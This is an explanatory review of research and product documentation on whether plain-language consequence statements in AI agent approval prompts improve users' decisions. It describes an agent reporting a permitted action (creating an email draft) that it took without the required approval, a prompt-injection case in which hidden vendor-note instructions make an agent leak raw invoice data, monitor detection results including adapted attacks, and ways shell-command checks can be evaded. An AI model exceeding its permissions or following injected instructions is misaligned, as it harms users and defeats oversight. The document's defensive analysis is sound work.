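# Plain-language consequence explanations in AI agent approval prompts: whether they change what users decide

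## What an approval prompt asks, and what a consequence explanation adds

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and gives its arguments. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model. The tool may be a file editor, an email account, a web browser or a shell, a program that runs typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one session of a coding agent can run through hundreds of these rounds with all the privileges of the person who started it.

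An approval prompt is a message that the harness shows the user before some tool calls, pausing the agent until the user allows or denies the action. It is modeled on the smartphone permission dialog, which appears when an app requests access to the camera or the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that this approach suits agents poorly, because a phone app needs a handful of resources while it runs, whereas an agent works out what it needs as it works and may need many.

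Suppose an agent is tidying a software project and comes across a stray folder whose name is a single character, a tilde. It proposes this command:

`rm -rf ~`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` includes everything inside, and `-f` suppresses further confirmation prompts. The shell reads the bare tilde at the end as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command would erase the user's documents, photographs and settings. The agent should have written `rm -rf ./~`, which removes only the stray folder. The example closely resembles one of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory.

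### Five kinds of added text

A prompt can show only the command, in which case understanding it depends entirely on the reader's knowledge of the shell. The designer can also add explanatory text, which varies in what it conveys.

| Added text | Example | What the user learns | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the action | "Delete the ~ folder" | The operation and the name of its target | Which folder that name leads to, and what is in it |
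| Rationale | "This folder is left over from a failed install" | Why the agent wants to act | What the command will do |
| Consequence explanation | "This permanently deletes your home folder, with your documents, photos and settings" | What will be different afterwards | Why the agent proposes it, and whether the user should mind |
| Risk label | "High risk" | How serious the action is on somebody's scale | What could go wrong, and to what |
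| Recommendation | "Recommended: deny" | Which answer somebody else would give | The grounds for that answer |

A rationale states why the agent or app requests an action, while a consequence explanation briefly states, in ordinary words, what will change if the action runs. People easily confuse the two because both seem to answer "what is this for?"

Comparing the harmless command `rm -rf ./~` with the disastrous one shows the difference. The same description fits both. The agent's rationale also fits both, and is sincere each time, because the agent has the same aim. A risk label computed from the form of the command, a forced deletion of a folder and its contents, would probably be the same too. But the consequence explanation must name the home folder in one case and a folder with a few leftover files in the other. A recommendation may also change if whoever makes it knows the effect,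 but then the user is mostly deciding whether to trust the recommender.

For many actions, a description such as "Delete notes.txt" explains the consequence well enough. It doesn't when the effect depends on something outside the command, such as how the shell expands a symbol or what an earlier step put into a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on such a case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may use the mail tool, and the file name is unremarkable, so no description of the sending step could reveal the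 problem. The paper proposes adding a sentence above the buttons that begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

### What current products show

The approval prompts that makers document mostly show the command itself, sometimes with a description or a rationale. An example that Anthropic reproduces from its coding agent, Claude Code, shows the name of the shell (Bash), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a notice that the command needs the user's approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again for similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse. The prompt includes nothing about what the command will change. Anthropic has a separate safeguard for some deletions, which prevents a user's saved permission rules from approving an `rm` command aimed at a path that Anthropic classes as critical.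 This safeguard affects whether the user gets to decide, but doesn't change the prompt's wording.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a reference for developers who build their own interfaces to the coding agent Codex, describes the fields of a command approval request. They include an optional reason, the command and the working folder, but no plain statement of effects. For file edits, Codex sends the proposed changes before it requests approval, so an interface can show the edit, which for a text file is close to showing the effect. For network access, OpenAI advises developers to show the destination and not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer, a second agent that judges requests in the user's place. The Codex app can attach a risk level to the record of such a review, which is separate from the approval request.

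Microsoft's documentation for its editor VS Code leaves users to work out what an action will do. *Manage approvals and permissions* directs them to check the tool's name and input parameters, and *Use tools with agents* mentions the command, file or destination, with the choices Allow Once and Skip. The introductory guide, *Explore Agentic Development*, gives this test for a terminal command: "If it looks right, approve it." `rm -rf ~` looks right to someone who has just seen a stray folder named ~ and doesn't know that the shell reads ~ as their home directory, which the command would delete.

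In a request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, one user asks for a button that would explain what each part of a command does, why the agent suggests it and what outcome to expect. Zhong and colleagues give somewhat broader evidence. They judged uninformative approval prompts to be a contributing cause in 31 of their 290 reports, though the reports are public complaints and demonstrations of things going wrong, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many prompts are opaque. In one of their examples, a Codex user wanted one word replaced in one file, and the prompt displayed a chained script that tested whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the substitution and searched the result. Short commands can be just as unclear. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises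 whatever the script contains.

The July 2026 survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems (20 papers and one open-source project without a paper) and tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. It sorted the systems by how users state what they permit, how software turns this into internal rules, and how it enforces the rules. The proposed systems mostly try to reduce the user's work. Only three of the 21 rely on a person to judge actions as they come up, and twelve include some feature meant to reduce how much users must specify. Four of the five commercial agents do ask the user, often many times, and when they don't ask, they tend to let another model decide. Users can find it hard to tell when this happens. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without any prompt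 even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval", and they reproduced this at least three times.

Michael and Roesner's categories cover permission systems but not the wording of prompts, so their survey cannot show how common consequence explanations are. It does show that approval prompts were still a main form of control in widely used agents in mid-2026. They acknowledge that their walkthroughs capture closed products at one point in time, and that these products change quickly.

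### From text to choice

A consequence explanation can only help if it gets through several steps, and it can fail at each one.

1. It is true. Cowork's prompt for deleting files carries a warning about how long the permission lasts. Michael and Roesner found that, contrary to the warning, starting a new task does not remove the permission from the old one, which still has it if the user reopens it.
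2. The user notices it. A person who presses Enter by reflex gets nothing from the best sentence ever written.
3. The user understands it. "Your home folder, with your documents" will mean something to most people. "Recursive removal of $HOME" will not.
4. The user weighs it, that is, compares the effect with what they wanted. In the invoice case the sentence about raw rows matters only to someone who remembers having said "totals only". Hossain and colleagues therefore show the original restriction on the same screen, and leave the user to judge whether the action breaks it.
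5. The choice reflects the judgement. A user can see the danger and still click yes to keep the work moving. The available buttons matter here too. Somebody who wants the stray folder gone and the home folder kept needs a way to express this, and Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to a refusal, which the model receives as the reason.

If each step in such a chain succeeded four times in five, given success at the step before, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three (0.8 multiplied by itself five times is 0.33). These figures are made up, and real steps affect each other. A longer sentence, for example, may be clearer to those who read it but have fewer readers. Still, the arithmetic is a reason not to treat a good result on comprehension as a result about decisions. Failure at the first step can also do more harm, because a false explanation that users read, understand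 and act on can leave them worse off than the bare prompt would have, while failure at any later step leaves them roughly where they would have been with the bare prompt. So it matters a lot whether the agent or a separate program writes the text.

An informed decision here is one in which the user understands what the action will change and answers by comparing that with what they want. It need not be cautious. A developer who knows that `rm -rf ~` will empty the home folder of a disposable test machine, and wants it empty, makes an informed decision by approving. A user who denies every request will also deny a disastrous command, but without being informed about it. It is therefore hard to tell from a single answer how the user reached it, so experimenters give users a goal and then show them many requests, some of which conflict with it.

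### Counting both kinds of approval

Hossain and colleagues score answers with two rates. The unsafe approval rate measures how often users approve an action when they should refuse it, and the legitimate approval rate measures how often they approve an action when it is harmless and wanted. A good prompt lowers the first and keeps the second high. They report both because an interface could eliminate unsafe approvals by scaring people into refusing everything, which would leave the agent unable to do anything. When Wu and colleagues had 205 people decide what data an imagined assistant could share, granting too much and granting too little were both common.

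Comparing the two approval rates shows whether a new prompt helps users tell harmful actions from harmless ones or only makes them approve less often. In a hypothetical example, users approve 60 of 100 harmful actions and 90 of 100 harmless ones. A designer adds a red banner, and the figures fall to 20 and 50. Users now approve 40 fewer harmful actions, but also 40 fewer harmless ones, so the gap between the rates is still 30 points. If a consequence explanation instead brought the figures to 30 and 88, the gap would grow to 58 points, and users would be much better at telling the two kinds of action apart. In signal detection theory, psychologists call this ability "sensitivity" and a general lean towards one answer "bias".

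Both things can happen at once. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, each interface had 20 participants, who saw equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With a conventional prompt, a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. With the interface built around a consequence statement the figures were 24.2% and 85.8%. The gap widened from 36.7 points to 61.7, so discrimination improved. The share of all requests approved also fell, from 73% to 55%, so people leaned less towards yes. (The second interface also displayed the user's original restriction and the history of events, so the consequence sentence cannot take the credit for the whole difference.)

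How much the small loss in legitimate approvals matters depends on how rare harmful requests are. They made up half of the requests in the experiment. Suppose instead that they are one in a hundred and that the same rates hold, which is a generous assumption. Out of 1,000 requests, the second interface would then stop about three more harmful actions than the first, but users would also refuse about 58 more actions that they wanted. Most people would accept that trade-off to prevent three emptied home folders, but probably not to prevent three misplaced calendar entries.

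## How the explanation is produced

When an agent asks to delete the stray folder from the earlier example, the harness receives a tool name and one argument, `rm -rf ~`. Neither shows that documents or photos would be deleted. To write "This permanently deletes your home folder, with your documents, photos and settings", the writer has to work out which folder the tilde stands for, look at what is in it, know that `rm` doesn't use the trash folder, and decide to mention the photos but not the several thousand cache files.

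The explanation can come from the agent itself, a second model, or an ordinary program that works from the recorded action. Each has different information, so each makes different mistakes.

### The agent writes it

Having the agent describe its own action takes the least computation of any method, since it adds only a few words of output. The developer adds a description field to the tool, next to the command field, and instructs the model to fill it in. The model writes both together, and the harness copies the description into the approval prompt. The model also has the whole conversation in its input, including the user's request and the files it has read, so it can relate the action to the task.

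The agent bases the description on the same reading of the situation as the command. An agent that has taken `~` for the name of the stray folder will write "Deletes the leftover ~ folder", and nothing in the procedure makes it check. An agent-written explanation is therefore likely to be good only when the agent has understood its command, but the user needs it most when the agent hasn't. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the attacker's note has already misled the agent that would describe the attachment. Their system never reads the agent's account of what it did.

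A developer can write stricter instructions, for example that the description must name every folder the command deletes. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows, because the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. The same presumably applies to descriptions. An instruction makes a good description more likely, but a bad one still reaches the user unless another program checks it against the command.

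### A second model writes it

Before version 2.1.257, Claude Code users could press Ctrl+E on the approval prompt for a Bash or PowerShell command to see what Anthropic calls a "model-generated explanation of the command". It is unclear from this description whether the agent's own model or another one wrote the explanation. Anthropic (2026) removed the feature on 1 September 2026 and gave no reason in the one-line changelog entry. The removal isn't evidence about whether such explanations help, since nobody outside the company knows how many people pressed the key or what they did next.

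Cursor users can get a similar explanation by keeping a separate chat open and pasting the command into it. Someone who appears to work for Cursor suggests this in the forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, and acknowledges that the approval card shows only why a classifier paused the agent, not what the command does.

A second model that receives `rm -rf ~` in a fresh chat, with no mention of stray folders, will very probably explain the tilde correctly, because nothing has suggested the wrong reading. But the command alone doesn't show whether it will run on a disposable test machine or a laptop with ten years of photographs, and any explanation of `python3 setup.py` without the script's contents is partly a guess. The developer can make more specific explanations possible by supplying the script, a listing of the folder, and the user's original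 request. Adding the agent's own reasoning, however, could bring back the misreading that the second model was meant to catch.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a second model to screen the assistant's actions in an experiment on people supervising an everyday assistant. For each of 18 scripted actions, the model received the user's task, the preceding scene, the current request and a neutral description of the action, but none of the assistant's dialogue. It let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This is encouraging, but the neutral descriptions came with the script, so the model only had to judge actions that someone else had already described accurately.

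Yan's reviewer returned only a verdict. According to OpenAI, the optional reviewer in Codex also gives a rationale for its decisions, for instance on shell commands that need to go beyond the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent normally works). After a refusal, the main agent has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. A rationale such as "outside the scope of the task" need not say what the action would do. But a reviewer that judges an action well must have worked out roughly what it will do, so asking it to add a sentence describing the effect seems a small step.

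Generating the explanation would require another model call, adding a wait and a charge each time. Explaining only on request reduces both, but then the user has to suspect a problem before seeing the explanation. Someone who thinks `rm -rf ~` deletes a stray folder, rather than their home directory, has no reason to request one.

### Software derives it

A short, routine program could explain `rm -rf ~` without a language model. It would expand the tilde as the shell does, recognise the resulting path as the user's home folder, count the files, and fill in a fixed sentence such as "Permanently deletes 48,210 files in /home/anna, your home folder, including Documents and Pictures." (The name and number are invented.) The same facts always produce the same sentence, and text that an attacker has planted in a document does not affect the wording.

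Some prompts already show facts of this kind. Since 10 September 2026, when Claude asks to edit the data of an artifact (a page it has made for the user), Claude Code's terminal prompt has shown the number of documents and who can open the artifact. The changelog doesn't describe how Claude Code gets these facts, but a program can look up both.

Shell commands are much harder. Claude Code analyses their text to decide whether it needs to prompt at all, and the rules that Anthropic documents give a good idea of how little the text can reveal:

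- `find` normally searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them. An unquoted wildcard in a `find` command triggers a prompt, because the shell might expand the wildcard into that very option.
- Moving to another folder and running `git` there triggers a prompt even if both steps only read, since git can execute scripts stored in the new folder.
- A rule meant to limit downloads to one website misses an address held in a variable, or a short link that redirects.
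- A command longer than 10,000 characters always triggers a prompt, as does one that Claude Code can't fully parse.

When a program only has to decide whether to ask the user, it can reasonably ask whenever it is uncertain. But if it also has to write the explanation and can't parse the command, the only accurate message it can show is that it can't determine what the command will do.

It is easier to describe a command's effects accurately after it has run. On 11 September 2026 Anthropic added a setting that lists the changes a command made to files and attaches the list to the command's result. An approval prompt appears before the command runs, so the system has to predict those changes or first run the command on a copy of the files.

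### What has to be classified

A single command can alter thousands of files, open network connections and write to a log. Even a program with all the facts would have to select the effects that matter to the user, which requires some way to classify them.

Yan derived a classification scheme from 538 tools on 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call outside tools. Each tool gets labels on three dimensions. "Action type" covers what the tool can do: read or search, create, modify, delete, send, spend, execute, control something physical, or handle credentials and identity, with another category for anything else. A tool can have several of these labels. "Data sensitivity" records whether it handles health, financial, location, credential or personal-communication data. "Externality" separates actions that affect only the user's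 environment from those that reach other people, money or the physical world.

Keeping the action type separate from the data label helps with cases like reading a bank record. The action is only a read, the mildest type, but the data label marks it as something a user might object to.

Reversibility isn't among the three labels, although Yan draws on earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who classified the actions of mobile-phone agents by impact and reversibility. This is a significant omission for a consequence explanation. Moving a file to the trash and erasing it with `rm` get the same three labels, because both delete the same data on the same machine, but only the explanation for `rm` should include the word "permanently". It is also hard to give a tool a fixed reversibility label, because reversibility depends on circumstances. A deleted file may be recoverable if there was a backup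 last night.

Users who set rules in advance need something simpler than three dimensions, so Yan's experiment gave them four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The first two combine an action type with an effect on others, the third is only an action type, and the fourth is based on the sensitivity of the data. Yan didn't intend the categories to cover every action, and five of the 18 scripted actions fit none of them. A category provides little more than the verb for an explanation.

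### How reliably a model assigns the categories

Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads the tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, and assigns the labels. The program stores them and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool.

To test the labels, three people independently classified 120 of the tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They agreed closely on action type, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and then tested the model on the other 100.

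On the held-out tools, the model's set of action labels exactly matched the human set in 69.0% of cases. Agreement was 90.0% when missing or extra secondary labels didn't count as errors. For data sensitivity, agreement was 77.8%, and for externality it was 86.9%. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so these figures aren't estimates for tools in general.

For explanations, the strict figure of 69% is a better guide than the lenient 90%, because the secondary effect is often the one the user hasn't thought of. Suppose a tool cancels a meeting and emails everyone who was invited. A model that labels it "delete" passes the lenient test because it has the main action right. But a user who reads "This deletes the meeting from your calendar" will be surprised when forty colleagues get an email.

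Language models seem to improve on simpler methods mainly in identifying these secondary effects. Across all 120 tools, searching the metadata for words such as "delete" or "send" identified the main action correctly 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model. Keyword matching identified the exact set of effects for 43.3% of tools, compared with 72.5% for the model, though the model's figure is slightly inflated because it includes the 20 tools used for refinement. A method based on broad read, write and administrator permissions reached only 16.7%.

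Yan also had the model classify ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Among the difficult ones, the action label varied for five tools, the sensitivity label for four and the externality label for five. If a product reclassified a tool for each prompt, a user could read in one prompt that the tool sends data to other people and in another that it doesn't. Yan's program stores the first answer, which keeps the wording consistent but also preserves any wrong label.

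To see what such errors would do, Yan simulated a user who forbids one category of action at a time. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was limited because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. An explanation that relied on these labels would sometimes leave out the effect that the user had forbidden.

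### Why tool metadata can't show what a call will do

All these percentages measure agreement with people who read the same metadata. Yan's annotators didn't run the tools or inspect their code, so even a classifier that always agreed with them could misclassify a tool whose metadata is wrong. In MCP, whoever supplies a tool writes its description, and no central authority checks that it covers everything the tool does. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions.

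Codex also relies on suppliers' descriptions of their own tools. OpenAI states that calls to app and MCP tools always require approval if the tool is marked as destructive, even if it is also marked as read-only. This is a sensible way to resolve the contradiction, but it depends on the supplier having added the destructive marking.

Even honest and complete metadata describes the tool, not a particular call. A shell tool has the same name and description whether the agent is about to run `npm test` or `rm -rf ~`. An email tool's metadata shows that it takes a recipient and a message, but not whether the agent is sending a birthday greeting or a spreadsheet of salaries. Yan's classifier assigns labels when the agent discovers a tool and never looks at the arguments of a particular call, so it can only establish what the tool can do.

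Adding the arguments makes the explanation much more informative, but they don't always show what the call will do. `rm -rf build` is harmless if the "build" folder contains only files that the computer can regenerate, but disastrous if someone has saved a thesis there. The text of the call is the same in both cases, so a program has to check the folder just before the command runs to write the right explanation. In the invoice example, even checking the file isn't enough. A program could open report.csv and find rows of figures, but the file wouldn't show that the user had asked for totals only.

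### Consequences that depend on earlier steps

Hossain and colleagues designed their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for this last problem. They distinguish local violations, which are evident from the proposed call (such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient), from cumulative ones, which a person can see only by connecting the call with what happened before.

The Ledger starts with a recorder that the agent can't alter. For every call the agent issues, the recorder stores the operation, the arguments, the files and accounts involved, the observed effects, and references to earlier events. A lineage tracker uses these records to build a network that shows which items were derived from others, were copied to others, or give somebody access. In the invoice example, the network links report.csv to the raw rows the agent made it from.

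The central rule is about what a new file inherits. Write L(z) for the set of sources that a file z may descend from. If the agent reads the inputs z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the tracker requires that

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup L(z_2) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

The new file's ancestry includes at least the combined ancestry of all its inputs, whether or not the agent copied text from each one. The rule errs toward keeping sensitive sources on the list, so raw invoice rows stay in the record even if the agent passes them through two intermediate files.

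In the invoice case, the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as what data it came from. A file of summary totals, which is what the user wanted, is also computed from the raw rows, so describing it as "built from raw invoice rows" would be true but misleading. Hossain and colleagues check a restriction such as "summary totals only" against the recorded derivation of the outgoing file, and in their example the record includes the step at which the agent selected raw rows.

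Just before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out what the action would do given this history, compares the result with the user's restrictions, and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Unknown", if the record is too incomplete to determine the effect.
- "Violation", if the record is complete enough and the effect breaks a restriction.
- "Allowed" in all other cases.

The monitor first checks that the record is complete, so a gap can't lead to a verdict of "allowed" or to an accusation. The consequence statement on the user's screen is based on the same evidence as the verdict, and the user can open the recorded events behind it. Each check takes a median of 24 milliseconds and makes no further calls to a language model, so the monitor adds very little overhead compared with a second model.

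Hossain and colleagues tested detection on 24 attack scenarios kept out of development, each in five scripted variants. This gave 120 moments at which the next action would break a restriction, which they matched with 120 harmless ones. The monitor flagged 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

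The six unknowns should count as misses if the purpose is explanation, because an unknown gives the user no consequence to read. They count as successes for a system that blocks whatever it can't clear, which would have stopped 113 of the 120. Local violations were easier to find (95.0%) than cumulative ones (86.2%).

The authors then removed parts of the monitor, and separately made its operating conditions worse, to see how many of the 80 cumulative violations it would still find.

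| Version or condition | Cumulative violations found, of 80 | False alarms, of 120 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 69 (86.2%) | 5 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 (60.0%) | 6 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) | 3 |
| Without the comparison with the user's restriction | 30 (37.5%) | 15 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 (75.0%) | 5 |
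| Some events missing from the record | 51 (63.8%) | 8 |

The drop to 20% without the accumulated record follows almost by definition, since these violations can't be seen in the call itself. The result without the user's restriction is more informative. The monitor found fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alarms, because it could only react to actions that look sensitive in general, and users often ask for sensitive actions. This suggests that an explanation writer also needs the user's original request, if only to know which of an action's many effects to mention.

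When the monitor blocked actions with no person involved, the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The 120 violations are variations on 24 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 120 unrelated cases would. Both agents were small open models limited to 15 actions per run. Most importantly, the monitor needs a complete and trustworthy record. That is difficult to get from real coding agents, because one call to `python3 setup.py` may read and write hundreds of files, and a recorder that logs only tool calls would register a single event. When Hossain and colleagues removed some events from the record and had the system block every unknown, the share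 of harmless runs that the agent could complete fell to 76.7%.

A monitor can also detect a violation without explaining it well. The system evaluation measured whether the monitor found the violations, while in the separate user study the statements on the screen were assumed to be correct. Yan's participants likewise read descriptions written for the experiment, with no live classifier categorizing the actions. Both studies tested how people respond to accurate text and how well a program finds or sorts consequences, but neither showed people explanations that a program had produced in real time.

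### Keeping the action to its description

An agent's description of an action can differ from what actually runs, so Hossain and colleagues take the tool, file and recipient shown on the screen from the recorder rather than from the agent's paraphrase. Their system ties the user's approval to the exact arguments the user reviewed, and checks again if those arguments change.

Parts of Claude Code follow a similar principle. On 14 September 2026 Anthropic added an option for installing plugins that accepts only the exact command shown in an earlier run, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any character of the command changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers options that extend permission beyond the present action, such as "don't ask again", only when the approval prompt can show "everything they would allow". Otherwise, the user can approve the action only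 once.

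## Whether users read it: repetition, timing and length

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blames "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. Anthropic published both figures in support of auto mode, a setting in which a second model (a classifier) allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

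There is little point in adding an explanation to a prompt that hardly anyone reads. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests because she would rather do things another way. A careless user refuses one harmful request and 29 harmless ones. Both have approved 970 requests, or 97%, but the careless user has approved nine harmful ones.

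The rate also depends on which actions trigger a prompt. Anthropic documents that Claude Code runs many read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking, so the rate excludes them. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a routine command, later counts exclude that command too. The rise from 93% to 97% may therefore reflect which prompts people saw more than how they read them.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of the gap must come from the plans themselves, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command such as `npm test`. A plan also tends to arrive before the work has started, when changing course is easy. Still, the same users evidently don't automatically approve every dialog Claude Code shows them.

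### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people are paying attention, an experimenter can plant a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, since only the displayed text had changed.)

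Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The decline fits habituation, the loss of attention to a repeated message. But roughly five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures.

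I take the result as good evidence that bare prompts can fail badly, but not as an estimate of how often developers approve dangerous commands in their own projects. The testers were paid to finish a task in a disposable environment that held none of their own files, so they had little reason to care what happened to it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Some testers may also have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic had a product to promote, and it compared people with its classifier rather than one prompt wording with another.

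### What experienced users do instead

As people gain experience, many stop answering prompts one by one. Anthropic's usage report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about the report, puts the share of sessions with full automatic approval at roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

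Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users who no longer get prompts can object only by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in the same data, with a subheading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

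Watching an agent works well enough when it is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but `rm -rf ~` may erase much of the home folder before the user finds the key to stop it. A session without prompts also has no place for a consequence explanation. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

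### Older evidence on dialogs and warnings

Researchers studied inattention to dialogs long before AI agents existed. Their results apply here only by analogy, because those dialogs interrupted different tasks and involved different risks.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog (a 2 × 2 × 3 design) on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The versions differed in features such as the politeness of the request and whether the button text pointed to a voluntary decision. Polite requests and voluntary-sounding buttons reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase it.

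Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people have had to accept so many software licence agreements that they blindly accept any dialog that looks like one. A polite dialog with an unusual button looks less like a licence agreement, so more people stop to think. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. They inferred the link to licence agreements, since they didn't control how many each person had seen before.

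If they are right, users can bring the habit of accepting to a prompt they have never seen. That would fit the poor results early in Anthropic's sessions. It would also put a consequence explanation at a disadvantage when it appears in the usual small grey text above the usual buttons.

The evidence from browser warnings is more hopeful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome recorded during normal browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that install harmful software or steal passwords) and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures a connection to a website, and 70% of Chrome's, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

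Most people heeded the malware warnings, so users don't ignore every warning. Continuing past a connection warning isn't always a mistake, since the warning may come from a badly configured site rather than an attack. The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret, because people choose their browser and the warnings differed in more than one way. Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

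Unlike an approval prompt, a browser's malware warning appears only when there is some reason to suspect the site, so seeing one is a sign of possible danger. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` looks much like its prompt for a dangerous command, so users learn very little about the risk from seeing a prompt.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet, external services or connected tools. The developers were apparently somewhat more careful with actions that sound worse, though 21% is still a lot for access to secrets.

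Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish cause, and it seems unlikely that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but the results don't support the hope that better-informed developers will automatically read their prompts.

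Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that an edit adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types, including destructive or privileged commands, without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This is encouraging for consequence explanations, which also preview an action's effect. But only six of the 76 links they tested between review practices and approval habits were statistically significant. In one of those six, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without close review.

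All of this is self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The researchers leave two hypotheses for others to test, one about whether previewing an action's effects leads to closer review and better decisions, and the other about whether people review less closely as requests accumulate. Anthropic's experiment is relevant only to the second.

### When to ask

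If each extra prompt uses up some of the user's attention, the designer has to decide when to interrupt. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. They studied checks on steps an agent had already completed, not approval before an action, so their results are more about when to interrupt users than about the prompt itself.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the real one, which someone reading only the text would have missed. For example, the log listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot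 showed July 9th selected.

Their model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected remaining time is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\,(D_m + F_m + R_m + V_{m-1})$$

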